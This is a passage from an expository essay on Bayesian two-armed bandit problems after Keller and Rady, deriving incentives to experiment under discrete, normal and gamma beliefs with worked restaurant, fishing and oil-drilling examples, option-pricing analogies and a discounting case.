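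The version with noise gives the shortest proof. If each quality the diner considers possible is replaced by a lottery with that quality as its average, her expected payoff from the new restaurant does not change, so neither does s − m. The effect on f depends on where the lottery's prizes fall relative to s, which is 6 here. If quality 5 becomes an even chance of 2 or 8, the average of max{s, μ} rises from 6 to 7, so f rises. If quality 5 becomes an even chance of 4 or 6, the average stays at 6 and f does not change. The same is true if quality 8 becomes an even chance of 7 or 9, since the average stays at 8.

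Such a lottery cannot lower f, because max{s, μ} is flat up to s and then rises linearly, which makes it convex. A mean-preserving spread therefore never reduces I. It raises I only if it replaces some quality with a lottery that has prizes on both sides of s, and only at beliefs where the risky arm looks worse than the safe arm, since I is already infinite at other beliefs.

The three restaurant qualities show the effect with nothing else going on. Give 2 and 8 a probability of q/2 each and 5 the remaining 1 − q. The mean is 5 whatever q is, and the variance is 9q. Since f = 6 + q and the cost of experimenting is 1,

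I = q.

A diner who is sure the restaurant is worth 5 has no incentive to try it. With k0 = 0.2, she should try it if she gives the two extreme qualities a combined probability above 0.2.

Evidence can produce this change. Suppose a dinner succeeds with probability 0.5 at a restaurant worth 5, 0.8 at a good one and 0.2 at a bad one. If the diner starts at q = 0.5, one success and one failure leave her mean at 5 but reduce q to 0.39, because mixed results are most likely at a middling restaurant. After three successes and three failures, q is 0.21 and she would still go back. After four of each, q is 0.14 and she would stop, although her mean is still 5. When 2 and 8 were the only possible values, one success and one failure left her belief unchanged.

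### Why variance is the wrong measure

A belief with a higher variance can give a lower incentive, even though the incentive rises with the variance in the q example. An even split between 2 and 8 has mean 5 and variance 9. A restaurant that is worth 5.95 with probability 0.95 and −13.05 with probability 0.05, perhaps because it makes some of its regulars ill, also has mean 5, but its variance is about 17. The incentive is 1 for the even split and 0 for the second restaurant, because nothing the diner could learn about the second restaurant would make her prefer it to one worth 6.

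That example violates Keller and Rady's assumption that the best possible quality exceeds s, but changing the qualities slightly, to 6.05 and −14.95 with the same probabilities, satisfies the assumption. The mean is still 5, the variance is about 21, and the incentive is 0.0475, which is too low to justify a visit when k0 is 0.2.

Neither of these beliefs is a mean-preserving spread of the even split, so they don't contradict the general rule. Rothschild and Stiglitz's test compares the areas under the two cumulative distribution functions to the left of each point. At the point s, that area equals E[max{s − μ, 0}], which is f − m. When two beliefs have equal means, one is therefore a spread of the other exactly when it gives at least as high a full-information payoff for every value of s. The even split has the higher f when the safe payoff is 6, but the restaurant worth 5.95 or −13.05 has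 the higher f when the safe payoff is 3, because knowing its quality would let the diner avoid the rare −13.05.

Variance ranks any two beliefs with the same mean, but mean-preserving spreads leave many pairs unranked. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ranking beliefs by variance always agrees with ranking them by the expected value of a function only if the function is quadratic. Because max{s, μ} has a kink, it is not quadratic, so variance does not always rank beliefs by their full-information payoff. The two rankings agree when the beliefs differ only by a uniform stretch around the mean.

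A result from the theory of search also separates the two tails. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considers closed boxes with unknown rewards, which a searcher may open one at a time for a fee before keeping the best reward found. The best strategy gives each box a reservation price and opens the box with the highest price first. Without delay or discounting, the reservation price z of a box with reward x and fee c solves

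c = E[max{x − z, 0}],

and the right-hand side is f − s with z in place of the safe payoff. Rearranging the rewards below z has no effect on the price, and spreading them out above it raises the price.

In one of Weitzman's examples, a research department can develop a project that will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability, or one that will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The safer project costs less, takes less time and has the higher expected reward. Developing the riskier one first still gives a higher expected present value, 56.3 against 55.9.

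A searcher pays a fixed cost to open a box, whereas a bandit player's cost of experimenting depends on the mean quality of the risky arm. If a box costs 1 to open and holds 2 or 8 with equal probability, its reservation price is 6, and it would still be 6 if the worse reward were 0. For the diner, lowering the bad quality from 2 to 0 leaves f − s at 1 but doubles the cost of experimenting to 2, so her incentive falls to 0.5. Because she learns by eating there, the qualities below s affect her decision, but only through the mean.

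### What the rule needs

The rule I > k0 depends on dividing the player's equation by k0 + k. Keller and Rady list four features that make this division possible: a background signal, no discounting, continuous time, and sources of information that are perfect substitutes. The first two came up in the two-quality case.

In discrete time, a second observation in the same period teaches less than the first. From p = 0.5, one dinner moves the diner's belief to 0.8 or 0.2, so the variance of her next belief is 0.09. Two independent dinners in the same week would give a variance of 0.132, less than twice as much, because the second often confirms what the first showed. A visit is therefore worth less in a week when a review also arrives, and how much less depends on V. As the periods get shorter, each observation carries less information and the overlap between observations shrinks, disappearing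 in continuous time.

Both sources must also give the same kind of information about the same unknown. Suppose a restaurant guide awards stars only to places worth 8 and doesn't distinguish 5 from 2, while dinners distinguish all three. The equation then contains two learning terms, k0·G_0V and k·G_1V, and dividing can't remove both. If the guide's reviews are only a noisier version of smoothly arriving dinners, G_0V is a fixed fraction of G_1V and the rule still holds with a smaller k0.

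The same difficulty arises if the arms differ across players. If a friend's taste is only loosely related to the diner's, the friend's good dinner raises the diner's belief by less than a good dinner of her own would, and the size of the increase depends on what she already believes. Keller and Rady add the case of a player with more than one risky arm. Visiting one new restaurant teaches the diner nothing about another, so no single quantity k0 + k measures how much she is learning.

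### A quality that changes over time

The 2015 paper works out the case of an arm whose quality switches at random, like the restaurant that changes its cook. Suppose that a bad restaurant turns good at rate a and a good one turns bad at rate b. A bad restaurant, which has probability 1 − p, may then have improved, and a good one may have declined, so that p drifts at the rate

D(p) = a(1 − p) − bp

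towards a/(a + b), the long-run share of time that the restaurant is good.

She can no longer aim to learn the truth once and for all, so the benchmark f is out of reach even in the long run. Keller and Rady replace it with θ*, the highest average payoff that any strategy can achieve. In terms of the shortfall V, their equation for one player is

0 = min over k of { θ* − s + k(s − m) + D(p)·V′(p) + (k0 + k)·GV(p) }.

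The drift term does not contain k0 + k, because the cook leaves at the same rate however often the diner visits. Dividing by k0 + k and collecting the terms as before leaves

(s − m) + [θ* − s + D(p)·V′(p) − k0(s − m)]/(k0 + k),

which the player wants to make as small as possible. She should use the risky arm when

θ* − s + D(p)·V′(p) > k0(s − m).

Where f − s used to stand, there are now two quantities that she can know only by solving the whole problem.

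For the diner with qualities 2 and 8, noise σ = 4 and k0 = 0.2, suppose good and bad spells both last 20 weeks on average, so a = b = 0.05. If she always knew the current quality, she would average 7 points a week. Solving the equation numerically gives θ* of about 6.53 and a cut-off of about 0.39, compared with 0.25 when the quality is constant. At the cut-off, θ* − s is 0.53, and the drift term subtracts 0.20. Her belief rises towards 0.5 even without a visit, which is a reason to wait, and what she learns today will be out of date after the next change of cook.

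When the restaurant's quality may change, noise also affects the diner's decision. Doubling σ from 4 to 8 raises the cut-off from 0.39 to about 0.49, while with constant quality it would stay at 0.25. She never gives up on the restaurant for good. With σ = 4, two failures from p = 0.5 lower her belief to about 0.06, but it would drift back up to the cut-off in about 14 weeks even if she read nothing.

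Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, study a monopolist that discounts the future and does not know which of its possible demand curves currently applies. Depending on the discount rate and the rates at which the demand curve switches, the firm either experiments heavily and tracks demand well, or experiments moderately and tracks it poorly. The best policy jumps between the two as these rates change.

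The quality can also respond to the player's choices, as when a diner enjoys a cuisine more the more often she eats it. Economists call arms that change while nobody uses them restless, and the best strategy for such problems is generally unknown. Fryer and Harms (2015), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, solve a case in which the risky arm's expected return rises while the player uses it and falls while she uses the safe arm, with schoolwork and job search as their examples. The best strategy is to use the risky arm first and, if the results are poor enough, to leave it for good. Fryer and Harms doubt that their version of the equation for V has an explicit solution, so their proof rearranges the order in which a player uses the two arms. It shows that using the risky arm earlier never lowers the expected payoff, because the player gets its information sooner and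 her skill does not decay in the meantime.

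## A continuous range of qualities: normal and gamma priors

So far the diner has considered only a few possible qualities, such as 2 and 8, or 2, 5 and 8, but a real restaurant could be worth 4.7 or 6.3 points. Keller and Rady extend their model to two kinds of belief that cover a continuous range of qualities. In the first, payoffs arrive continuously with Brownian noise, and the belief about μ is a normal distribution, or bell curve. In the second, payoffs arrive as separate events of equal size, μ is the average number of events per unit of time, and the belief about μ is a gamma distribution, which gives no weight to negative values.

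Each of these beliefs has two parameters, and evidence changes their values but not the type of distribution. The player still learns at a rate proportional to k0 + k, so she again uses the risky arm when I exceeds k0.

### The full-information payoff under a normal belief

Let m be the mean of the belief and τ its precision, so that the variance is 1/τ and the standard deviation 1/√τ. The formulas use two standard functions. The first, φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), is the height at x of a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The second, Φ(x), is the area under that curve to the left of x. Let

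z = (s − m)√τ,

the number of standard deviations by which the safe payoff exceeds the mean. If the diner expects 5 points and the familiar restaurant offers 6, z is 1 when her standard deviation is 1 and 0.5 when it is 2.

The full-information payoff is the average of max{s, μ}, and the calculation splits it at s. The quality lies below s with probability Φ(z), and an informed player then takes the safe arm, so this part contributes sΦ(z). The other part is the integral of μg(μ) over all qualities above s, where g is the density of the belief. The slope of a bell curve at μ is g′(μ) = −(μ − m)τg(μ), and rearranging this gives

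μg(μ) = mg(μ) − g′(μ)/τ.

Integrated from s upwards, the first term on the right gives m[1 − Φ(z)]. The second gives g(s)/τ, because g falls from g(s) to zero, and since g(s) = √τ·φ(z) this equals φ(z)/√τ. The two parts together are

f = sΦ(z) + m[1 − Φ(z)] + φ(z)/√τ.

The first two terms give the expected payoff of a player who chooses at random, taking the safe arm with probability Φ(z) and the risky arm otherwise. The third is the gain from instead taking the risky arm exactly when it is better. For m = 5 and s = 6, f = 5.05 + 0.79 + 0.24 = 6.08 when the precision is 1, and f = 4.15 + 1.54 + 0.70 ≈ 6.40 when it is 1/4.

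### Counting in standard deviations

Subtracting s leaves

f − s = φ(z)/√τ − (s − m)[1 − Φ(z)],

and dividing by the cost of experimenting, s − m, gives the incentive to experiment for any mean below s:

I = φ(z)/z − [1 − Φ(z)].

The safe payoff, the mean and the precision affect the incentive only through z. For example, a belief with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 4 both have z = 1, so both give an incentive of 0.083.

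| z | Probability that the risky arm is better | Incentive to experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.396 |
| 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

With k0 = 0.2, the cut-off is z ≈ 0.71. If her standard deviation is 2, the diner should try the new restaurant when she expects more than 4.59 points. The threshold rises to 5.29 points if her standard deviation is 1, and to 5.82 if it is 0.25. Making the background signal ten times weaker raises z only to about 1.5.

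Bickel also measures the gap between two options in standard deviations. The oil company's well looked half a standard deviation better than not drilling, and perfect information about it was worth $3.96 million. The bell curve is symmetric, so perfect information would be worth the same if the company expected to lose $10 million on the well instead of earn it. Its incentive to experiment would then be 3.96/10 = 0.396, the same as the diner's at z = 0.5. The incentive is infinite for the well Bickel describes, because drilling already looks better.

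### How the mean and the precision enter

Since the slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z), most terms cancel when one differentiates the formula for I, and what remains is

dI/dz = −φ(z)/z².

Raising the mean by one unit lowers z by √τ, and raising the precision by one unit increases z at the rate z/(2τ). Hence

∂I/∂m = √τ·φ(z)/z², which is positive, and

∂I/∂τ = −φ(z)/(2τz), which is negative.

At m = 5 and τ = 1 these are 0.242 and −0.121. So for small changes, raising the precision by 0.2 cancels the effect of raising the mean by 0.1.

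The mean affects both parts of the ratio. Raising it by one point adds 1 − Φ(z) to f and reduces the expected immediate loss from experimenting by one point. The precision affects only f. Lowering it from 1 to 1/4 at a mean of 5 raises the incentive from 0.083 to 0.396. With k0 = 0.2, a diner who expects 5 points at the new restaurant should therefore try it if the standard deviation is 2, but not if it is 1.

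Once m reaches s, both diners should try the new restaurant whatever their precision, because doing so gives up no expected payoff. Precision still affects the value of information. When m = s, f − s equals φ(0)/√τ, or about 0.4 standard deviations, so knowing the restaurant's true quality is worth 0.8 points a week to a diner with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.4 to one with a standard deviation of 1.

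### Good news that lowers the incentive

If the diner's payoffs have noise σ, evidence equivalent to t weeks of dinners raises the precision of her belief from τ to τ + t/σ². Her new mean is the average of the old mean and the observed average payoff, weighted by τ and t/σ² respectively.

With σ = 4, as before, and a starting belief with m = 5 and τ = 1, sixteen weeks of dinners add 16/16 = 1 to the precision, which doubles it. If those dinners average 5.2 points, slightly better than she expected, her mean rises to 5.1. But z also rises, from 1 to 0.9 × √2 = 1.27, so her incentive falls from 0.083 to about 0.038. To keep her incentive at 0.083, the dinners would have to average 5.59, which would raise her mean to 5.29. Any average between 5 and 5.59 raises her mean but lowers her incentive to go back.

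Under a normal belief, precision grows by the same amount whatever the payoffs turn out to be. This diner therefore cannot become less certain after a good dinner, as the diner who thought the restaurant was worth either 2 or 8 could. Disappointing news reduces her incentive to experiment both by lowering the mean and by raising the precision.

News that is exactly as expected also lowers it. Suppose she starts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and everything she observes averages 5. She stops when her precision has risen from 0.25 to 0.5. This would take four weeks with dinners alone, but reviews add a fifth to what she learns from dinners, so it takes a little over three.

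### An option price and a search rule

Keller and Rady say that the variance captures the "option value" of experimentation. For a normal belief, the comparison with financial options is exact. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price K, called the strike price, on a later date, so it pays the later price minus K if that is positive and nothing otherwise. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier worked with prices that follow a Brownian motion. *Vanna-Volga Method for Normal Volatilities* (2018) gives the call price in his model as

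(F − K)Φ(d) + σ√T·φ(d), with d = (F − K)/(σ√T),

multiplied by a discount factor. Here F is the current forward price, σ the volatility and T the time to expiry. If K is the safe payoff, F is the mean of the belief and σ√T is its standard deviation, then d = −z and the formula is f − s. The path of the price before expiry does not matter. As *A Black-Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model* (2021) notes, the formula requires only that the final price have a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation.

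So f − s is the option value of being able to move to the risky arm, measured against the safe payoff. The gain f − m is the price of the opposite option, a put, which gives the right to leave the risky arm for the safe one. An option buyer pays once, whereas the bandit player gives up s − m for as long as she experiments.

Engineers use the same formula to decide what to test next. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes methods for finding the best settings when each test takes a lot of time or money, as in training a neural network. The most common method scores each untested setting by its expected improvement, the average amount by which its result would exceed the best result so far, counting shortfalls as zero. If the belief about the result is normal, expected improvement equals f − s with the best result so far in place of the safe payoff.

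As with Weitzman's boxes, the cost of a test does not usually depend on the result, so the search has no reason to divide the expected improvement by s − m. It can therefore rank options differently from a bandit player. If the best result so far is 6, a setting with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 has an expected improvement of 0.083, and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 4 has an expected improvement of 0.333. The search would test the second setting first. A bandit player has the same incentive to experiment in both cases, because the expected payoff she gives up by using the second arm is also four times as large.

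The two measures also weigh the mean differently. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025), the effect of a small rise in the mean on expected improvement, divided by the effect of an equal rise in the standard deviation, is [1 − Φ(z)]/φ(z). For the incentive to experiment, the ratio is 1/z. At z = 1, the first ratio is 0.66 and the second is 1. Both shrink towards zero as z grows, so for an option that looks far worse than the alternative, a small rise in the standard deviation matters much more than an equal rise in the mean.

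In the standard version of the search problem, tests have no noise, so one test reveals a setting's true value. The diner learns much less from one dinner. For noisy tests, Frazier describes another score, the knowledge gradient, which is the expected rise in the best available mean after one more test. Bickel's formula for imperfect information gives the knowledge gradient for the diner with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. A week of dinners with σ = 4 would shift her mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.89, which is worth 0.059 points for every later week, compared with 0.396 for complete knowledge. If the noise doubled, the week would be worth only about 0.0035, but her incentive to experiment would still be 0.396 because it does not depend on the noise.

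### A total that never stops growing

When the list of qualities was finite, the background signal kept the total shortfall finite for any reasonable strategy, but this result fails for continuous beliefs. A normal belief gives weight to qualities extremely close to s, and the diner takes a very long time to learn which side of s such a quality is on.

Suppose she has reached a precision of τ. The chance that the true quality lies within about one standard deviation of s is roughly proportional to 1/√τ, and so is her weekly loss if she then picks the wrong restaurant. Her expected weekly shortfall is therefore proportional to 1/τ. Precision grows at most in proportion to time, so the shortfall after t weeks shrinks no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t over an unlimited future is infinite, so her total shortfall is infinite under any strategy, although it grows only with the logarithm of time.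 The total is finite for any single quality other than s, but averaging over qualities arbitrarily close to s makes it infinite. The same argument applies to a gamma belief.

Keller and Rady note that an unbounded range of qualities requires changes to their proof, but omit the details. The rule I > k0 is still easy to justify. The diner's precision depends only on the total information she has received from dinners and reviews, and the rule minimises her shortfall per unit of information at every belief. It therefore reaches any given precision with the lowest expected loss of any strategy.

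### Payoffs that arrive one at a time

Fishing fits the second kind of belief better than dining. An angler can go to a lake where she catches 6 fish a day on average, or try a new lake with an unknown average of μ fish a day. Fish bite at random moments, so the catch is a Poisson process. Other anglers' reports about the new lake are the background signal, again with k0 = 0.2.

Her belief about μ is a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, whose density is

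g(μ; α, β) = [β^α/Γ(α)]·μ^(α−1)·e^(−βμ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Its mean is α/β and its variance α/β². Updating is simple. Each fish raises α by one, and β goes up with the time she has observed, so α counts fish and β counts days. The belief α = 5, β = 1, written (5, 1) for short, has a mean of 5 and a variance of 5.

The derivation of f again splits the average at s, and with G for the cumulative distribution function the part below s contributes s·G(s; α, β). Above s, the calculation uses the fact that multiplying the density by μ raises the power of μ by one. The result is a gamma density with shape α + 1, multiplied by the mean:

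μ·g(μ; α, β) = (α/β)·g(μ; α + 1, β).

This gives

f = s·G(s; α, β) + (α/β)·[1 − G(s; α + 1, β)],

and, for α/β below s,

I = {(α/β)·[1 − G(s; α + 1, β)] − s·[1 − G(s; α, β)]} / (s − α/β).

When α is a whole number, the bracketed term 1 − G(s; α, β) is the probability that a lake averaging exactly s fish a day yields fewer than α fish in β days. For the belief (5, 1), the probability of fewer than five fish in a day at an average of six is 0.285, and the probability of fewer than six is 0.446. Then f − s is 5 × 0.446 − 6 × 0.285, or 0.518 with unrounded probabilities. Since experimenting gives up 1 fish a day on average, the incentive is also 0.518.

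### Two ways to become more certain

For a normal belief, one can raise τ and leave the mean alone. The rate β of a gamma belief is not a precision in this sense, because raising it lowers the mean α/β as well as the variance. Its effect on I is

∂I/∂β = −(m/β)·{[1 − G(s; α + 1, β)] + I}/(s − m),

where the first term in braces comes from the fall in f and the second from the higher cost of experimenting. Moving from (5, 1) to (5, 2) reduces the mean from 5 to 2.5 and the variance from 5 to 1.25, and the incentive drops from 0.518 to 0.0015. Most of this drop is pessimism.

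Raising only the precision of a gamma belief requires raising α and β in proportion, so that the mean α/β stays fixed. Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, describes normal, gamma and several other beliefs in a common form, with a prior mean and a prior weight. The weight acts like the number of observations that the belief already contains. It equals τ for a normal belief (with suitable units) and β for a gamma belief. Moving (α, β) from (5, 1) to (10, 2) doubles the weight and halves the variance to 2.5 while the mean stays at 5, and the incentive falls from 0.518 to 0.282.

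Yu compares such beliefs through the ratio of their densities. The ratio of the second density to the first is proportional to μ^5·e^(−μ), which rises until μ = 5 and then falls. The heavier belief therefore has more probability in the middle and less in both tails. Because the two means are equal, the lighter belief is a mean-preserving spread of the heavier one and so has the higher f.

Raising α alone makes high qualities relatively more likely all along the range, so the angler becomes more optimistic and her incentive rises. Raising β has the opposite effect.

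### Fish and dry spells

The gamma belief jumps when a fish arrives and slides gradually while none does. At (5, 1), one more fish takes the angler to (6, 1). Her mean is then 6, the same as at the known lake, so her incentive jumps from 0.518 to infinity. At (10, 2), where her mean is also 5 but rests on more evidence, one more fish raises her incentive from 0.282 to 0.911.

During a dry spell, α stays fixed and β grows. From (5, 1), the incentive reaches 0.2 when β is about 1.12. While she is fishing the new lake she collects 1.2 days' worth of information per day, so this takes a tenth of a day, or one hour of a ten-hour fishing day. Given her belief, there is a 57% chance that she neither catches a fish nor hears of one in that hour. From (10, 2) she would give up after about half an hour, because she is already closer to the cut-off.

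Back at the known lake, she still hears reports from the other lake, but at a fifth of the speed. If a fish is reported soon after she leaves, her belief becomes about (6, 1.12), her incentive jumps to 0.95 and she returns to the other lake. After nearly a full day without a reported fish, β passes 1.31, and a single fish is no longer enough to bring her back there.

The mean at which she gives up rises as she gains experience, from 4.46 fish a day when α is 5 to 4.57 when α is 6 and 4.85 when α is 10. With more evidence, she accepts a smaller expected loss.

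Good results can lower the angler's incentive too. If she starts at (5, 1) and sees 16 fish in three days of observation, one more than she expected, her mean rises to 5.25 but her incentive falls from 0.518 to about 0.256. Unlike the normal belief, the gamma belief can become less precise, because each catch raises its variance as well as its mean. Time without a catch lowers both.

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies two firms that race to make a discovery and learn about its unknown arrival rate in a similar way. Keller and Rady cite the paper as a model with gamma beliefs. Each firm pays a running cost to stay in the race and becomes more pessimistic as time passes without success. A firm whose rival has already left quits when the expected arrival rate times the value of the prize falls to the running cost.

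This is the myopic rule, which gives no weight to learning, because the first success ends the race and so cannot inform any later choice. The angler can catch more fish after the first one, so she should try the unknown lake when she expects 5 fish a day there, and stay until she expects fewer than 4.46, even though the known lake offers 6.

### Normal and gamma beliefs with the same mean and variance

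With the mean at 5 and the safe payoff at 6, the incentives compare as follows.

| Variance | Gamma belief (α, β) | Incentive, gamma | Incentive, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (25, 5) | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| 2.5 | (10, 2) | 0.282 | 0.253 |
| 5 | (5, 1) | 0.518 | 0.480 |
| 12.5 | (2, 0.4) | 0.998 | 0.967 |
| 25 | (1, 0.2) | 1.506 | 1.534 |
| 50 | (0.5, 0.1) | 2.125 | 2.349 |

Keller and Rady attribute the gamma belief's advantage to a higher variance raising its option value by more. The higher variance spreads a gamma belief only over positive qualities, but spreads a normal belief over the whole number line, including negative ones. The figures at variance 5 support their explanation. The new lake has a smaller chance of being better than the known one under the gamma belief, 0.285 against 0.327 under the normal belief. But if it is better, the average gain is 1.82 fish a day under the gamma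 belief and 1.47 under the normal one, because the gamma distribution has a longer upper tail.

At high variances the order reverses, and the explanation no longer holds. A gamma belief with a mean of 5 and a very high variance must put most of its probability close to zero. Since μ cannot be negative, max{μ − s, 0} is never more than μ, so f − s cannot exceed the mean m. The incentive therefore stays below m/(s − m), which is 5 in this example, however uncertain the angler is, whereas under a normal belief it has no upper bound.

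The ceiling also sets a lowest mean at which experimenting can be worthwhile. With s = 6 and k0 = 0.2, m/(s − m) equals k0 when m = 1, so an angler who expects less than one fish a day should never try the new lake, no matter how little she knows about it. Under a normal belief, a high enough variance can justify trying an arm with any mean.

### Trading the mean against the variance

Keller and Rady plot these trade-offs in two diagrams, one for each kind of belief, with the mean and variance as coordinates and with s = 6 and k0 = 0.2. Each curve joins beliefs with the same incentive to experiment. The diagrams are for four players, but experimentation begins at the lowest curve, I = 0.2, just as it does for one player. All the curves slope downwards because a lower mean requires a higher variance to keep the incentive the same.

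For a normal belief, a constant incentive means a constant z, so the variance along each curve equals (s − m)²/z². At the cut-off of z ≈ 0.71, the variance is about 2(s − m)², so doubling the gap between the safe payoff s and the mean m quadruples the variance she needs to justify experimenting. The gamma belief has no such formula, so the required variance is found numerically.

| Mean | Variance needed, normal | Variance needed, gamma |
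|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 32 | 26 |

Keller and Rady find the two diagrams strikingly similar, with somewhat steeper curves in the normal case. The table shows this for the lowest curve, where a given fall in the mean requires a larger rise in variance under a normal belief than under a gamma belief. The gamma case is steeper on the highest curve, where I = 3.2 and all four players use the risky arm full-time. At a mean of 5, full-time use by all four requires a variance of 85 under a normal belief and about 150 under a gamma belief.

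They also conclude that the variance has a diminishing influence as the mean approaches the safe payoff. This is true in the sense that little variance is needed there. At a mean of 5.9, a variance of 0.02 is enough for a single player with a normal belief to experiment, and more variance does not change the decision. Along the cut-off curve, however, the variance matters more when the mean is near the safe payoff. An extra 0.01 of variance makes up for a mean that is 0.025 lower when the mean is 5.9, but only about 0.001 lower when it is 4.

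### Replacing the curve with a list

Discrete beliefs are easier to handle, so Keller and Rady suggest approximating a normal or gamma belief by a list of possible qualities. As evidence accumulates, the belief concentrates on the listed values closest to the truth. They caution that if the truth lies between two listed values, a belief that puts weight on both would keep a positive variance however long the player learns.

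With smooth payoffs and Bayes' rule, the belief usually settles on the single nearest value. Suppose the diner allows only for 2, 5 and 8, and the restaurant is really worth 6.4. Since 5 is closer to 6.4 than 8 is, she eventually becomes almost certain that the restaurant is worth 5 and stays at the familiar one, losing 0.4 points a week for good. This mistake can happen only if the truth and the nearest listed value lie on opposite sides of s, so the weekly loss is at most half the distance between neighbouring values. That limit is 1.5 points for a list in steps of 3 and 0.05 for steps of 0.1.

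## A player who discounts the future

So far the player has given a dinner ten years from now the same weight as tonight's. Most economic work on bandit problems assumes instead that a payoff t years away counts for only e^(−rt) of its value, where r is the discount rate. Her total payoff is then finite under any strategy, and she can compare strategies by their totals without a background signal. Economists usually multiply the total by r, which converts it into the steady yearly payoff that would be worth the same to her. In these units, a player who always uses the safe arm gets s, and one who always uses the risky arm expects m.

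Let U(p) be the payoff from the best strategy when the risky arm is good with probability p. The player can always stay with one arm, so U is at least as large as both s and m. *Bandit Problems with Lévy Payoff Processes* (Cohen and Solan, 2009), an earlier version of the paper discussed above, also uses the full-information payoff f as an upper bound, since knowing the arm's type from the start cannot lower the best payoff.

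A patient player with a background signal earns the full-information payoff f on average in the long run and minimises her losses along the way. For a player who discounts, those early losses permanently reduce her payoff U, which stays below f unless she already knows the arm's type.

### An arm that pays nothing if it is bad

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study the simplest case. A bad risky arm pays nothing, while a good one pays lump sums at random times, at rate λ, and averages g per unit of time, with g above s. The first lump sum proves that the arm is good, and the time until it arrives has an exponential distribution, hence the name. One example in the paper is an oil company that can explore a new site or keep working an old one.

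Suppose a prospector has one drilling crew. The old field earns 4 million dollars a year. The new site is either barren or good, and a good site produces a strike worth 20 million dollars every two years on average, so λ = 0.5 and g = 10. She discounts at 10% a year, so r/λ = 0.2.

A myopic prospector drills the new site only if 10p exceeds 4, which requires p above 0.4. A forward-looking one is willing to drill at lower values of p. As long as she drills and finds nothing, Bayes' rule implies that her log odds that the site is good fall at the rate λ, here by 0.5 a year. At some cut-off belief she returns to the old field permanently.

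To find the cut-off, consider drilling for one more short interval dt when she is about to give up. She expects to lose (s − pg)dt of current payoff. With probability pλdt she has a strike, learns that the site is good, and earns g instead of s from then on. At discount rate r this permanent gain is worth (g − s)/r. If she finds nothing, she goes back to the old field as planned. At the cut-off the cost and the expected gain are equal:

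r(s − pg) = λp(g − s).

With the numbers above, 0.1 × (4 − 10p) = 0.5 × 6p, which gives p = 0.1. In general

p* = (r/λ)s / [(r/λ + 1)(g − s) + (r/λ)s],

which is the formula that Keller and colleagues obtain for a single player.

An informed prospector would earn g if the site is good and s if it is not, so f − s = p(g − s), while the cost of experimenting is s − m = s − pg. Dividing the indifference condition by λ(s − pg) therefore gives

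I(p*) = r/λ.

She should drill as long as her incentive to experiment exceeds r/λ, the discount rate multiplied by the average wait for a strike at a good site. Here that is 10% a year times two years, or 0.2. Without discounting, the threshold was k0, the strength of the background signal. A perfectly patient prospector who received free reports at a fifth of the speed of drilling would also stop at p = 0.1.

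### What the option is worth

While she drills, her payoff from the best strategy is

U(p) = gp + (s − gp*) · [(1 − p)/(1 − p*)] · [Ω(p)/Ω(p*)]^(r/λ),

where Ω(p) = (1 − p)/p is the odds against a good site. Below the cut-off, U equals s. At p = 0.2 the formula gives 2 + 3 × 0.889 × 0.850, or about 4.27.

Cohen and Solan show that for every payoff process they solve, the optimal payoff above the cut-off is m, the expected payoff from using the risky arm for ever, plus an option value. They describe m as the expected payoff if no information is available, but an uninformed player who could choose would take the safe arm whenever p is below 0.4. At p = 0.2 their option value is 4.27 − 2 = 2.27 million a year, of which 2 million is available without any learning, by staying at the old field. Drilling with the right to stop adds the other 0.27 million.

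Both numbers are option values. The larger is the value of being able to switch to the safe arm, compared with always using the risky arm, and the smaller is the value of being able to try the risky arm, compared with taking the safe payoff.

| p | m | U | f | U − s | U − m | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.6 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.27 | 5.2 | 0.27 | 2.27 | 1.2 |
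| 0.4 | 4 | 5.40 | 6.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.79 | 7.6 | 2.79 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8.33 | 8.8 | 4.33 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

As the prospector becomes more optimistic, the option value over the safe arm rises and the option value over the risky arm falls, just as f − s rises and f − m falls. She can secure less than a quarter of the value of perfect information at p = 0.2 (0.27 of a possible 1.2) and 58% at p = 0.4.

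The 0.93 shortfall from the full-information payoff at p = 0.2 has two sources. Without a strike, her belief falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in 1.6 years, and she then leaves. If the site is barren, she has earned nothing for those 1.6 years, which reduces her expected payoff by 0.48. If it is good, there is a 44% chance that it has produced no strike by then, and leaving it reduces her expected payoff by another 0.45.

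A lower cut-off would reduce the second loss and increase the first. Rothschild first described such mistakes in 1974, and Keller and colleagues note that they become rarer as players become more patient.

Her initial belief may also be wrong. Cohen and Solan compare an optimist, whose initial probability is too high, with a pessimist, whose probability is too low by the same amount. If the true probability is 0.2, a prospector who starts from 0.28 and otherwise plays optimally gets 4.22, and one who starts from 0.12 gets 4.13. The optimist drills too long at a barren site, but the pessimist leaves a good site too early, which lowers the payoff more here. The pessimist does better only if α, which equals r/λ in this example, is below 1 and both initial beliefs are high enough, which for this prospector means above 0.73.

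### A limit on the total sacrifice

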